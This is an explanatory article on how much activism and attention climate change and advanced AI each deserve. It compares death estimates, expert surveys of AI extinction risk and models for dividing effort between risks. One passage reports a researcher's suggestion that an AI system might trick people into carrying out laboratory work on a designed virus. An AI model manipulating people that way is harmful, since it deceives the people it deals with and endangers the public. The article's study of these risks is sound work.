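# How many activists each global risk deserves: proportion in attention and activism

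## The complaint that one risk has too few activists

Proportion in attention and activism is the question of how much concern and how many campaigners each global risk should have relative to the others. These risks include climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The question usually comes up when somebody complains that one risk gets a great deal of effort while another gets too little. The two risks are most often climate change and AI, and people disagree about which of them is neglected.

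Stéphane Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, complains that far less is being done about the risk of people losing control of highly capable AI systems than about climate change. He is a company director who invests in and advises Australian AI firms, and The Ethics Centre published his essay on 26 June. For climate, he lists the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate science), the Paris Agreement, net-zero pledges, hundreds of billions of dollars for cutting emissions, and disclosure rules that now bind listed companies in Australia. For AI, he lists a few underfunded national safety institutes, some voluntary promises by developers, and a community of alignment researchers (people who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) small enough to fit in one conference hall. He thinks the climate effort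 is enormous by comparison, though not sufficient. He calls the imbalance an ethical problem as well as a policy one because, in his view, nobody reached it by weighing the two risks.

He thinks climate change draws more activists because it is easier to see. Scientists measure it with thermometers, satellites and ice cores, and governments have established terms for discussing what to do about it. He concedes that the probability of an AI catastrophe is more uncertain, but he thinks the worst case is worse, harder to reverse and possibly sooner. He wants an intergovernmental panel on AI, sponsored by the UN and modeled on the IPCC, but does not ask anyone to choose between the two risks.

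Part of what Chatonsky asked for already existed when he wrote. The UN General Assembly had approved the terms for an independent scientific panel on AI in August 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025). Five days after his essay appeared, the UN (2026) released the 40-member panel's preliminary report, and the panel plans a comprehensive one for 2027. Chatonsky wanted more than this, including a new assessment perhaps every six months and protection for researchers who are first to spot misbehaving systems. The panel also covers seven fields, from economics to child safety, so loss of control gets only part of its time. The asymmetry between institutions is therefore real, but somewhat smaller than he described.

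### The same complaint from the other side

In 2023 many AI scientists and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, agreeing that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That year, for Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, David Moss and colleagues asked 1,101 people in the United States whether they agreed with the statement, and why. Among the 342 who disagreed, the most common reason, given by 36%, was that other priorities mattered more, and climate change came up particularly often. One respondent expected the environment to wipe out humanity long before AI could. Another wanted resources moved from AI to climate change and social movements, which reverses Chatonsky's complaint and adds a demand that one cause give up resources to the other. Smaller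 groups denied that AI would cause extinction (23.4%) or thought it was not a threat yet (21.6%).

The 36% comes to about 123 people, or roughly 11% of everyone Moss and colleagues asked, and they did not weight the sample to match the US population. The statement's wording also encourages people to rank risks. Many of the dissenters objected to the comparison with nuclear war, and some of them might still support action on AI. Rethink Priorities warns that people may give reasons they came up with afterwards. Among the younger half of the dissenters, 43.3% named other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older half, but this finding was exploratory and shouldn't be given much weight.

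The two causes also share some supporters. Bill McKibben, one of the best-known climate campaigners in the United States, and the climate scientist Alan Robock both signed the Center for AI Safety statement.

Complaints that AI gets too much attention were already in the press in 2023. Price (2023), a philosopher who helped to run two Cambridge centres that study such risks, quotes a *Washington Post* article in which critics accused people worried about AI of obsessing over one kind of catastrophe "to the exclusion of many others". The complaints grew much louder in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The warning drew wide attention for some weeks. An editorial writer in The Indian Express' *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* replied that AI would have to "get in line" behind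 nuclear weapons, floods and heat waves. Margi Prideaux (2026), in *The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine*, described people in her community huddling over a meme about AI extinction when the floods in Nepal had already dropped out of the headlines. A columnist in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) complained instead that talk of extinction distracts from harms the AI industry does now, such as job losses and the environmental damage from data centres.

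The complaint that one risk has too few activists assumes that both risks are real, but some critics who seem to be making it are disputing one of the risks. Philip Ball's October 2026 article, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, disputes Coxon's claim itself, saying that the press gave it far too much credence and let the industry set the terms of debate. Someone who thinks a risk is close to zero will think any attention to it is excessive, and the way to settle that disagreement is to argue about the risk.

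### Two blanks in "proportionate"

Anyone who calls concern "disproportionate" needs to specify two things. The first is what people are dividing among the risks, which could be attention, worry, activists, paid work or money. The second is what each risk's share should be proportional to, which is usually the total harm the risk threatens, the part of that harm people could prevent, or the good one more person would do.

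Chatonsky fills the first blank with institutions, money and researchers, and Prideaux fills it with what people talk about. Jack Hopkins (2026), in the September newsletter *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won’t*, calls AI a bigger priority than climate change and says that AI lacks public urgency. Few of these writers mention activists. An activist, here, is a person who takes part, paid or unpaid, in public campaigning on a risk. Someone who joins a march for emissions cuts is an activist. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes protests against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), where a typical demand is that company heads agree to pause if everyone else does. A paid organiser of those protests is also an activist. An alignment researcher who never campaigns is not, however much the work helps.

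The choice matters because different counts can rank the risks in opposite orders. Climate change has far more institutions working on it than AI does, but Americans, at least, seem to worry about it less. David Brancaccio's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (Marketplace, 2026) reports on a nationwide survey of fears that Chapman University ran in spring 2026. AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, both above climate change. These are fears about politics and money, so they tell us little about how many people fear losing control of AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the end of September, comes closer to measuring that fear. It found that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, though its headline figures include nothing on climate change for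 comparison. Still, in late 2026 it is much easier to defend the claim that governments neglect AI than the claim that the public does.

Many complaints also assume that there is a fixed amount of activism or worry to share out. In a thread on how to make climate activists care for other existential risks, a participant on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where effort does the most good, says that causes compete for activists as charities compete for donations, because there are only so many activists. The supply of activists may be fixed while the supply of worry is not, or the reverse. A cause may also be losing attention to something other than the rival cause named in the complaint. A writer in The Quint's *COP31*, on the UN climate summit of November 2026, blamed wars and the cost of living for pushing climate change out of people's minds.

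The second blank is harder to fill, and an invented example helps. A town has 70 volunteers. Half build flood walls and half work to prevent a landslide. Over the next ten years, there is a 50% chance of a flood that kills 12 people, a 10% chance of a flood that kills 40, and a 1% chance of a landslide that kills 400.

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. For the floods that is 0.5 × 12 + 0.1 × 40 = 10 deaths, and for the landslide it is 0.01 × 400 = 4. Walls can prevent only 2 of the 10 flood deaths, because most of the houses lie too low. Drains would cut the chance of a landslide from 1% to 0.25% and so prevent 3 of the 4 deaths, but nobody will know where to dig them until the town pays a surveyor. The marginal value of a volunteer is the good that one more would do, given what is already there. For now, one more volunteer would prevent 0.02 deaths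 on the walls and none on the hillside.

| Standard | Floods | Landslide | What follows for the 70 volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected deaths | 10 | 4 | 50 on floods, 20 on the landslide |
| Preventable deaths | 2 | 3 | 28 on floods, 42 on the landslide |
| Deaths that one more volunteer would prevent | 0.02 | 0 | No split, but the next volunteer should join the floods |

With 35 volunteers on each risk, the flood campaigners can correctly complain that they are 15 short, and the landslide campaigners that they are 7 short. A newcomer with a free weekend should choose by marginal value rather than by either complaint, and so should work on the flood walls. A newcomer with money should pay the surveyor, because the landslide campaign currently needs money rather than more people. Someone who asks only which danger is "neglected" will miss that difference.

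Most published complaints are based on total harm. Chatonsky, for example, says that the worst case for AI is worse. Total harm is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't determine whether more activists would help. Hopkins comes close to addressing this. He describes climate change as a failure of will and AI as a failure of knowledge, and says that only one of those responds to pressure. He presumably means will, in which case a march might do more good for climate change than for AI, even if AI is the greater danger.

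Much of the risk from pandemics looks preventable at low cost. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* cites a 2019 report, published before COVID, which warned that a pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people and put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. Governments mostly did not pay. The essay rejects the case for AI extinction but agrees that the world spends too little on guarding against catastrophes, so someone can think effort is badly out of proportion to risk without taking Coxon's side.

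### Catastrophic and existential risks

People who argue about proportion also mix up two sizes of harm. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm across much of the world, such as the pandemic in that 2019 report, which would kill tens of millions of people and leave nearly everyone else alive. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An AI system that killed everybody would cause extinction, while a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would permanently destroy humanity's prospects even if it killed few people.

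Prideaux gives a recent example of the confusion. Researchers asked 272 AI experts about the most severe harms over the next five years, and the experts gave many categories of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a "catastrophic outcome". This meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. People then repeated the result as a 10% chance of extinction. A 10% chance of a million deaths is 100,000 expected deaths, while a 10% chance of everyone dying is about 800 million. If the first figure is right, any share of effort based on the second will be thousands of times too large. Prideaux also complains that a threshold of this size sounds apocalyptic when people apply it to AI, while they treat equal or greater harm from climate change as still under debate.

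Climate change does not fit neatly into either definition. A participant in the forum thread takes it as common knowledge that climate change is a global catastrophic risk but not "a true X risk" (an existential one), while Prideaux writes of a terminally heating world. Someone who accepts her description will give climate change a very different share from someone who accepts the participant's, however many activists it already has.

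To judge whether one risk has too few activists compared with another, one has to estimate the harm from each, turn it into a share of effort, and check whether concern for one reduces concern for the other. One also has to know how many activists each risk has and what more of them would achieve. Nobody can settle what a person or a movement owes to either cause without first correcting for the known errors in how people judge large harms.

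## Estimating the harm expected from climate change and advanced AI

Anyone estimating the harm from a risk must first decide what to count. Deaths are the simplest unit. Economists often prefer welfare, because it lets them add lost income to lost lives, but they then have to put a price on a year of life. People who worry most about extinction also count everything humanity would have gone on to do. The choice of unit changes how the two risks compare, because heat mostly kills older people, while extinction would kill people of every age. Counting lost years of life instead of deaths therefore makes the harm from climate change smaller relative to the harm from extinction caused by AI.

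The comparison also depends on the period covered. Most of the deaths in climate projections come late in the century, while the AI forecasts that made the news in September 2026 were about the next ten years. An economist who discounts future deaths at 2% a year counts a death in 2096 as a quarter of a death in 2026, which makes climate change look smaller relative to AI. Newspapers can easily get the period wrong. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone "within the next decade" at more than 10%. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which has about four years left. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, Hubinger was giving a personal view and thinks the risk from today's models is low.

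The estimate for climate change also depends on future emissions, and the estimate for AI depends on how far developers go and whether anybody stops them. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that building superintelligence with current methods would end in catastrophe. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he said that the median AI researcher sees something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". The survey question he seems to have had in mind doesn't include the condition "if we keep building it". A researcher who expects governments to step in could therefore answer 10% and still think the risk would be much higher if building continued.

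Estimates of harm can include two groups of future people. Some will exist whatever happens and may die early in a hotter world, while others will never exist if humanity dies out first. A person can consistently care about a child born in 2060 who later dies of heat and think that people who never exist lose nothing. Someone who holds both views can accept the usual climate totals but will count extinction as 8 billion deaths, without adding the people who would never be born.

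### Deaths from a warmer climate

Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, estimated how many people will die from the temperature changes that emissions cause. He started from DICE-2016, a model of the world economy and climate based on William Nordhaus's work. In DICE, economic activity produces emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces output. Bressler calculated that deaths made up less than 5% of the damage in DICE, so he added a link from temperature to the death rate. He surveyed 100 studies and built the link from the three that came closest to meeting his criteria, which included global coverage and some allowance for people adapting to heat.

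The link is a curve:

δ(T) = β₁T + β₂T²

Here T is the warming since preindustrial times, β₁ and β₂ are numbers Bressler fitted to the three studies, and δ(T) is the rise in the death rate, so 0.05 means 5% more deaths. If L is the population in a given year and d is the death rate without climate change, the extra deaths that year are L × d × δ(T). Adding these up from 2020 to 2100 gives the total. Because of the squared term, deaths rise faster than temperature. The central estimate is roughly 100,000 extra deaths a year up to 2 °C of warming, and more than four million a year at 4 °C.

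The mortality cost of carbon is the number of extra deaths by 2100 caused by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020. For each year, Bressler multiplies the warming that the tonne adds by the rise in the death rate per degree and by the number of people who would have died that year anyway. The sum is 0.000226 deaths per tonne, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes, which is about what three and a half Americans emit in their lifetimes. An extra million tonnes would kill 226 people, including 5 between 2046 and 2050 and 40 between 2096 and 2100.

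The total is 83 million deaths on the high-emissions path, where warming reaches 4.1 °C by 2100. It is 9 million on the path that comes out best when deaths are counted, where the world stops emitting carbon by 2050 and warming reaches 2.4 °C. Bressler told State of the Planet (2021), Columbia University's climate news site, that the second path is an update to DICE and not necessarily the best policy.

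Bressler's estimates of deaths per tonne are highly uncertain. His low estimate is negative, which means warming would save lives on balance, presumably because fewer people would die of cold. His high estimate is three times the central one.

The 4.1 °C path now looks too pessimistic. According to *The global temperature-related mortality impact of earlier decarbonization*, a study of Australian emissions that reuses Bressler's model, the path assumes that output per person grows by about 2% a year while the carbon emitted per dollar falls by only 1.5%, so emissions keep rising as the population grows. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected about 2.8 °C of warming this century under current policies. A straight line between Bressler's two totals gives about 26 million deaths at 2.8 °C, but his curve bends upwards, so his model would probably give somewhat fewer.

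Later studies have looked more closely at where people would die. Bressler, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Estimates of Country Level Temperature-Related Mortality Damage*, estimated separate mortality curves for individual countries. Pierre Masselot and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Medicine*, projected about 2.3 million extra deaths in 854 European cities by 2099 if countries do little to cut emissions and people do not adapt. That figure already subtracts the deaths that milder winters would prevent. Since one might expect milder winters to help in Europe, it is some evidence against Bressler's low estimate.

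Welfare estimates depend even more on assumptions. Adding deaths to the DICE model raised Bressler's social cost of carbon, the dollar damage from emitting one more tonne, from $37 to $258. That figure falls to $135 if a year of life is worth one year of average consumption and rises to $789 if it is worth sixteen. One of the three studies behind his curve estimated about $38 for deaths alone, but it counted lost years instead of lost lives and gave more weight to lives in rich regions. Valuing every life equally, as Bressler does, raised that study's estimate to $149.

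All of these totals leave out a lot. Bressler counts deaths from temperature but omits those from war, infectious disease, hunger and flooding, because he found too few usable projections. He thinks these omissions probably make his figures too low. A smooth curve also cannot represent tipping points, such as the start of an ice sheet's irreversible collapse. Deaths from conflict are especially hard to assign to a single risk. If drought helps start a war between nuclear powers, the deaths could be counted under climate change, under nuclear war, or mistakenly under both.

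Parncutt (2019), in *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming*, tried to include deaths from hunger, disease, violence and migration, and estimated that 2 °C of warming would cause roughly a billion deaths. He thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 300 million to 3 billion. Parncutt is a musicologist, and he offers only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It covers deaths over one to two centuries, so it isn't directly comparable with a total for 2100. It is mainly useful for showing how high the total could be if indirect deaths are as numerous as he believes.

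Parncutt and Bressler roughly agree about the harm from a single tonne. Parncutt's rule is one death per 1,000 tonnes of carbon, or about 3,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Their totals differ because Parncutt applies his rate to all of the roughly one trillion tonnes of carbon that would cause 2 °C of warming, while Bressler's rate is for one extra tonne on a path that ends above 4 °C, where his curve is steepest. Multiplying Bressler's rate by a trillion tonnes of carbon would give over 800 million deaths, ten times his own total for a much hotter world.

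### Probabilities for AI

Estimates of the risk from AI rely on people's judgment because they can't be extrapolated from past AI catastrophes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ended in October, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The participants were experts on the various risks and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term forecasts. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were about 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters.

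Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post on the results, explains that the tournament counted a fall in population to below 5,000 as extinction, even if a few people survived on remote islands. The experts' median estimate of the extinction risk from AI was eight times the superforecasters', though participants were meant to persuade each other. Superforecasters have earned trust on short-range questions, but nobody has been able to test whether their skill extends to forecasts for 2100. The forecasts are also four years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

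Surveys of AI researchers have produced higher estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey that asked 2,778 researchers for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey series, conducted another round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median had risen to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

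The doubling of the median makes the shift in opinion look larger than it was. Most people choose a round number when asked for a probability like this, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording of the question. In the newer round, 51% did, with all the wordings pooled. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The researchers answered in December 2024, so their answers don't reflect the events of 2026.

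The survey question also covers outcomes in which AI systems permanently take power from people but leave them alive. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the headlines about the 2023 survey all gave a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, which leaves out disempowerment, as Scher did. An estimate of expected deaths needs only the probability of extinction, but nobody knows how respondents divided their 10% between the two outcomes.

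Wording has a large effect on other answers in the same survey. Researchers in the 2024 round put an even chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, they put the even chance at 2098. The two events are very similar, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers are 56 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys.

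O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, think that researchers should not have to supply probabilities. In their view, asking for them treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. In the summer of 2024, they asked 4,260 researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. Only 3% named existential risk, and 4% named alignment and control.

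That 3% is a share of people, so it should not be compared with the tournament's 3%, which is a probability. A researcher can think that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity and still worry most about fraud next year, and Portfolio makes much the same point. But in O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, 87% also said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, which is harder to reconcile with the AI Impacts survey. Few people would say that about a technology with a one-in-ten chance of causing extinction unless they expected enormous benefits. The two samples may differ, or many researchers may not act on the percentages they give.

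Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, had already replied in *FAQ* (2025) to the charge that only a handful of people answered the extinction questions. Her team randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question, plus a separate question about extremely bad outcomes, and in 2023 every version had a median of 5% or 10%. The invitations did not reveal the topic, which should have made it harder for worried researchers to select themselves. She adds that even if the least worried 5% had all dropped out partway, the median would still have been 5%.

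Grace also compares response rates, giving 15% for her 2023 survey and 4% for O'Donovan's. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 of 99,516 invited people who started the survey, while the 4% counts only the 4,260 included in the analysis. Grace has the stronger argument here, but her advantage has shrunk because the 2024 round got replies from only 10% of the addresses it used. Her tests of people who dropped out can't show what the other 90% think. The sample probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list.

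Survey answers can vary greatly depending on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people attending a public event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their median answer to a similar question fell in the 40–60% band. The organisers had changed the question to ask about "unimpeded" AI development, but they also say that the audience was self-selected.

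Some newer figures add little. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models from 33 developers gave a median answer of 10.0% to the AI Impacts question. Their answers varied far less than researchers' answers do, but the models were probably trained on text that discusses these same surveys, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

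Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. But International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

AI could also cause harm short of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the study whose "catastrophic" threshold people mistook for extinction, also asked its 272 experts which risks worried them most for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, though only 27% put them in their top three, and the concentration of power ranked second. An estimate based only on the chance of extinction leaves out any deaths from such attacks, much as Bressler's total leaves out war and hunger.

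### Ord's table and RAND's assessment

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance that each of many risks will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He gives AI 1 in 10, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and climate change and nuclear war 1 in 1,000 each. His total is 1 in 6, or about 16%. Astral Codex Ten compares this with the tournament's 1% and 6% as if all three were chances of extinction, but Ord's figure also includes catastrophes that leave people alive without a future worth having. That difference explains some of the gap between him and the forecasters.

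On Ord's scale, AI is a hundred times as large a risk as climate change. People could settle many arguments about proportion with this ratio if they trusted it, but the numbers are Ord's own rough judgements, and he would not claim that they are accurate to within a factor of two. The scale also gives no weight to disasters from which humanity recovers, so the 83 million deaths in Bressler's high-emissions scenario would change Ord's estimates only through any small effect they had on the chance of permanent collapse.

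RAND (2024), a US research organisation, compared AI and climate change with asteroids, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes for the Department of Homeland Security. Congress had asked for the comparison. RAND's definition of existential risk covers only human extinction, so a permanent worldwide tyranny would not qualify. AEI's *global existential risks* reproduces this definition.

RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* describes the causes, possible consequences and uncertainties of each of the six risks, and whether the risk will change over the next decade. It doesn't rank them on a single scale, and it gives a likelihood only where its researchers think one is feasible. Geologists and astronomers can count past eruptions and impacts, for instance, but nobody has a comparable record for AI. This approach makes it clearer than Ord's does how much is unknown, and a government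 can use it to see which risks are growing. But nobody can use it to divide activists between AI and climate change, because it doesn't provide a ratio of their expected harms.

### The break-even probability

A simpler method avoids having to decide how likely AI extinction is. There are about 8 billion people, so a 1% chance of killing all of them is 80 million expected deaths, close to Bressler's high-emissions total of 83 million. If climate change is certain to kill 80 million people, AI's expected death toll is higher only if its chance of causing extinction is above 1%. The tournament's superforecasters put that chance at 0.38%, or about 30 million expected deaths, and its experts put it at 3%, or 240 million.

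The line moves with the climate estimate:

| Climate deaths | Basis | Break-even chance of AI extinction | Superforecasters (0.38%) | Domain experts (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | Bressler, 2.4 °C | 0.11% | AI larger | AI larger |
| 26 million | Straight line between his totals, 2.8 °C | 0.33% | AI slightly larger | AI larger |
| 80 million | Rounded from his total for 4.1 °C | 1% | Climate larger | AI larger |
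| 1 billion | Parncutt, 2 °C, one to two centuries | 12.5% | Climate larger | Climate larger |

At the warming that current policies would bring, even the superforecasters' estimate implies slightly more expected deaths from AI than from climate change, though the margin is far too small to rely on. With Parncutt's estimate of a billion deaths, climate change has the higher expected toll, even using the 10% that AI researchers gave in the latest survey. Anyone who is sure that AI is the larger threat to life is therefore also relying on a view about how many people will die from hunger and war in a warmer world, which Bressler's model does not count.

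The 10% should be reduced before it goes into the table, because some of it may represent disempowerment without mass killing. If all of it meant extinction, the expected deaths would be 800 million. If half of it meant disempowerment without mass killing, they would be 400 million. The calculation also leaves out AI disasters that kill many people but not everyone, which would raise the total. The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 9% and the chance of extinction at 1%, so most of the disasters they expected would leave many survivors.

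Counting years of life lost instead of deaths also lowers the break-even probability of extinction. To use invented figures, if the average person killed by heat loses 10 years of life and the average person killed in an extinction loses 40, then 80 million climate deaths equal 20 million extinction deaths in years lost, and the break-even probability falls from 1% to 0.25%.

Future generations make a much larger difference. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another thousand years, with 100 million births a year. Extinction would then cost 8 billion lives now and prevent 100 billion later, for a loss of 108 billion. Eighty million deaths are only 0.07% of that. But it would be unfair to count future people for AI alone, because climate change might cause extinction too. If q is the chance that it does, D the number of people it otherwise kills, and N the number who lose out from extinction,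 the break-even probability for AI is:

p = q + D/N

If q is 0.1%, Ord's figure for an existential catastrophe from climate change, p is 0.17%. Every estimate in the table is above that, including the superforecasters'. As N grows, D/N approaches zero and p approaches q. Someone who gives full weight to a very long future can therefore almost ignore the 83 million deaths and compare only how likely each risk is to end humanity. Prideaux, who wrote of a terminally heating world, would presumably choose a much higher q than Ord did, so the two could disagree about proportion even if they agreed about AI.

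### Whether to multiply such uncertain probabilities

Some critics think nobody should make these estimates. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a trustworthy probability needs either a record of similar events or a well-supported theory of how the event would happen. Insurers have a record of house fires, but forecasters of AI extinction have neither a record nor a theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard these forecasts as little more than guesses expressed as percentages.

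Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and now leads AI science at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Putting a date on the forecast does not fully answer her objection. If everyone is still alive in 2036, that would not disprove Hubinger's estimate, because it allowed up to a 90% chance of that outcome.

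Small errors in the estimated probability become large when multiplied by the world's population. An error of a tenth of a percentage point, which most survey respondents would not notice making, changes the expected toll by 8 million deaths, nearly as many as Bressler estimates for 2.4 °C of warming. The errors probably don't cancel out. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million cannot guess too low by much, but can easily guess far too high by writing 1%.

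The usual reply is that a person who refuses to give a number still has to decide what to do. A campaigner who spends no time on AI because the probability of a catastrophe is unknown is acting as if it were close to zero, which ignorance doesn't justify. Suppose someone cannot tell whether the chance is 0.1% or 10% and gives the two equal weight. The average is about 5%, or 400 million expected deaths, which is well above the estimate at 0.1%.

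This reply works only if the 10% estimate belongs in the average. Without a test for which estimates to include, the largest number would dominate the result, and anyone could raise the average by announcing a 50% chance. People can test an estimate by arguing about the steps that would lead to extinction. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that a designed virus would more likely fail than work, because so much has to go right in the laboratory. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied, in effect, that an AI system might trick people into doing the laboratory work. Evidence could support or weaken both claims, and each would change the probability, even though neither produces a percentage.

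Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the difference between 3% and 0.38% is too unreliable to support a ratio between the risks. Comparing the risks with the break-even probability takes less precision, since a person needs to know only whether the chance of AI extinction is above or below it. At 2.4 °C, for example, anyone who says that climate change threatens more deaths than AI has to believe either that the chance of AI extinction is below about 1 in 900 or that Bressler's count is much too low. The second belief is quite defensible, given how much he leaves out.

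The climate figure still deserves more trust than the AI figure. Bressler's range runs from lives saved to three times his central estimate, but his curve is based on records of deaths in hot and cold weather, and each summer adds more.

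## Turning expected harm into a share of effort

If AI threatens ten times as many deaths as climate change, how many times as many activists it should have depends on how quickly the value of another activist falls as a movement grows. The right multiple is ten under one assumption, but about three or about a hundred under others that are not much less plausible. The larger risk may also be harder to reduce, as in the town where walls could prevent only 2 of 10 flood deaths. In that case, the ratio of total deaths is the wrong starting point.

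### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists usually break the value of one more person working on a problem into three factors. Importance is the harm that solving 1% of the problem would prevent. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in people would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person increases the number working on the problem, so it is high when few people work on it. The best-known version comes from *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity that calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability".

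Here are two invented risks, one of them ten times larger than the other:

| | Larger risk | Smaller risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| People already working on it | 500 | 50 |
| Importance (deaths prevented per 1% solved) | 1,000 | 100 |
| Tractability (% solved per 1% more people) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neglectedness (% increase from one more person) | 0.2 | 2 |
| Deaths prevented by one more person | 20 | 20 |

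The last row is the product of the three factors. The percentages cancel, which leaves deaths prevented per extra person. A newcomer does no more good by working on the larger risk than on the smaller one, because the larger risk already has ten times as many people. If the larger risk had only 100 people, a newcomer would add 1% to its workforce and prevent 100 deaths.

Tractability is the hardest of the three to estimate. 80,000 Hours used to score it by judgment, but later redefined it as the share of a problem that people would solve if they doubled the resources spent on it. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, doubling resources might remove 10% to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, and only 1% where it is slow.

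### The best split of 1,100 people

The table shows where the next person should go. To find the best division of a whole workforce, one has to know how the value of another person changes as people join. Let x be the number of people already working on a risk, and let w be a weight for the harm they could prevent. Suppose that one more person adds:

w / x^η

The exponent η (eta) sets how fast the value of adding one more person falls as a movement grows. When the movement doubles in size, that value drops to 71% of what it was if η is 0.5, to half if η is 1, and to a quarter if η is 2.

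If the next person would do more good on one risk than on the other, moving somebody across would improve the total. In the best split, therefore, one more person is worth the same on both risks:

w₁ / x₁^η = w₂ / x₂^η

Rearranging gives the ratio of people:

x₁ / x₂ = (w₁ / w₂)^(1/η)

With any number of risks, each one's share of the people is proportional to w^(1/η). Take 1,100 people and two risks with weights of 10 and 1:

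| η | How the good done grows with the number of people | Larger risk | Smaller risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | With the square root | 1,089 | 11 |
| 1 | By the same amount with each doubling | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | Towards a ceiling | 836 | 264 |

A risk with ten times the weight gets ten times as many people only when η = 1, which economists call logarithmic returns. The three-factor framework is also easiest to use in this case, because w is then the total expected harm multiplied by tractability. If the larger risk is ten times as harmful but half as tractable, the weights are 5 to 1 and the best split is about 917 to 183.

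Choosing the wrong η wastes less effort than the table might suggest. If returns are logarithmic, 1,100 people split 836 to 264 do as much good as 1,021 people split correctly, so the mistake wastes the work of about 79 people. Splitting them 1,089 to 11 wastes the work of about 128. Ignoring the sizes of the risks and sending 550 people to each wastes the work of about 354. So an activist with only a rough idea of η still has good reason to care about the weights.

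### The total number of people

The rule divides 1,100 people but does not tell anyone whether 1,100 is the right number. That depends on what they would do otherwise. Call the value of a person's best alternative v, in the same units as w. People should keep joining a risk until one more of them would add only v, so at η = 1:

x = w / v

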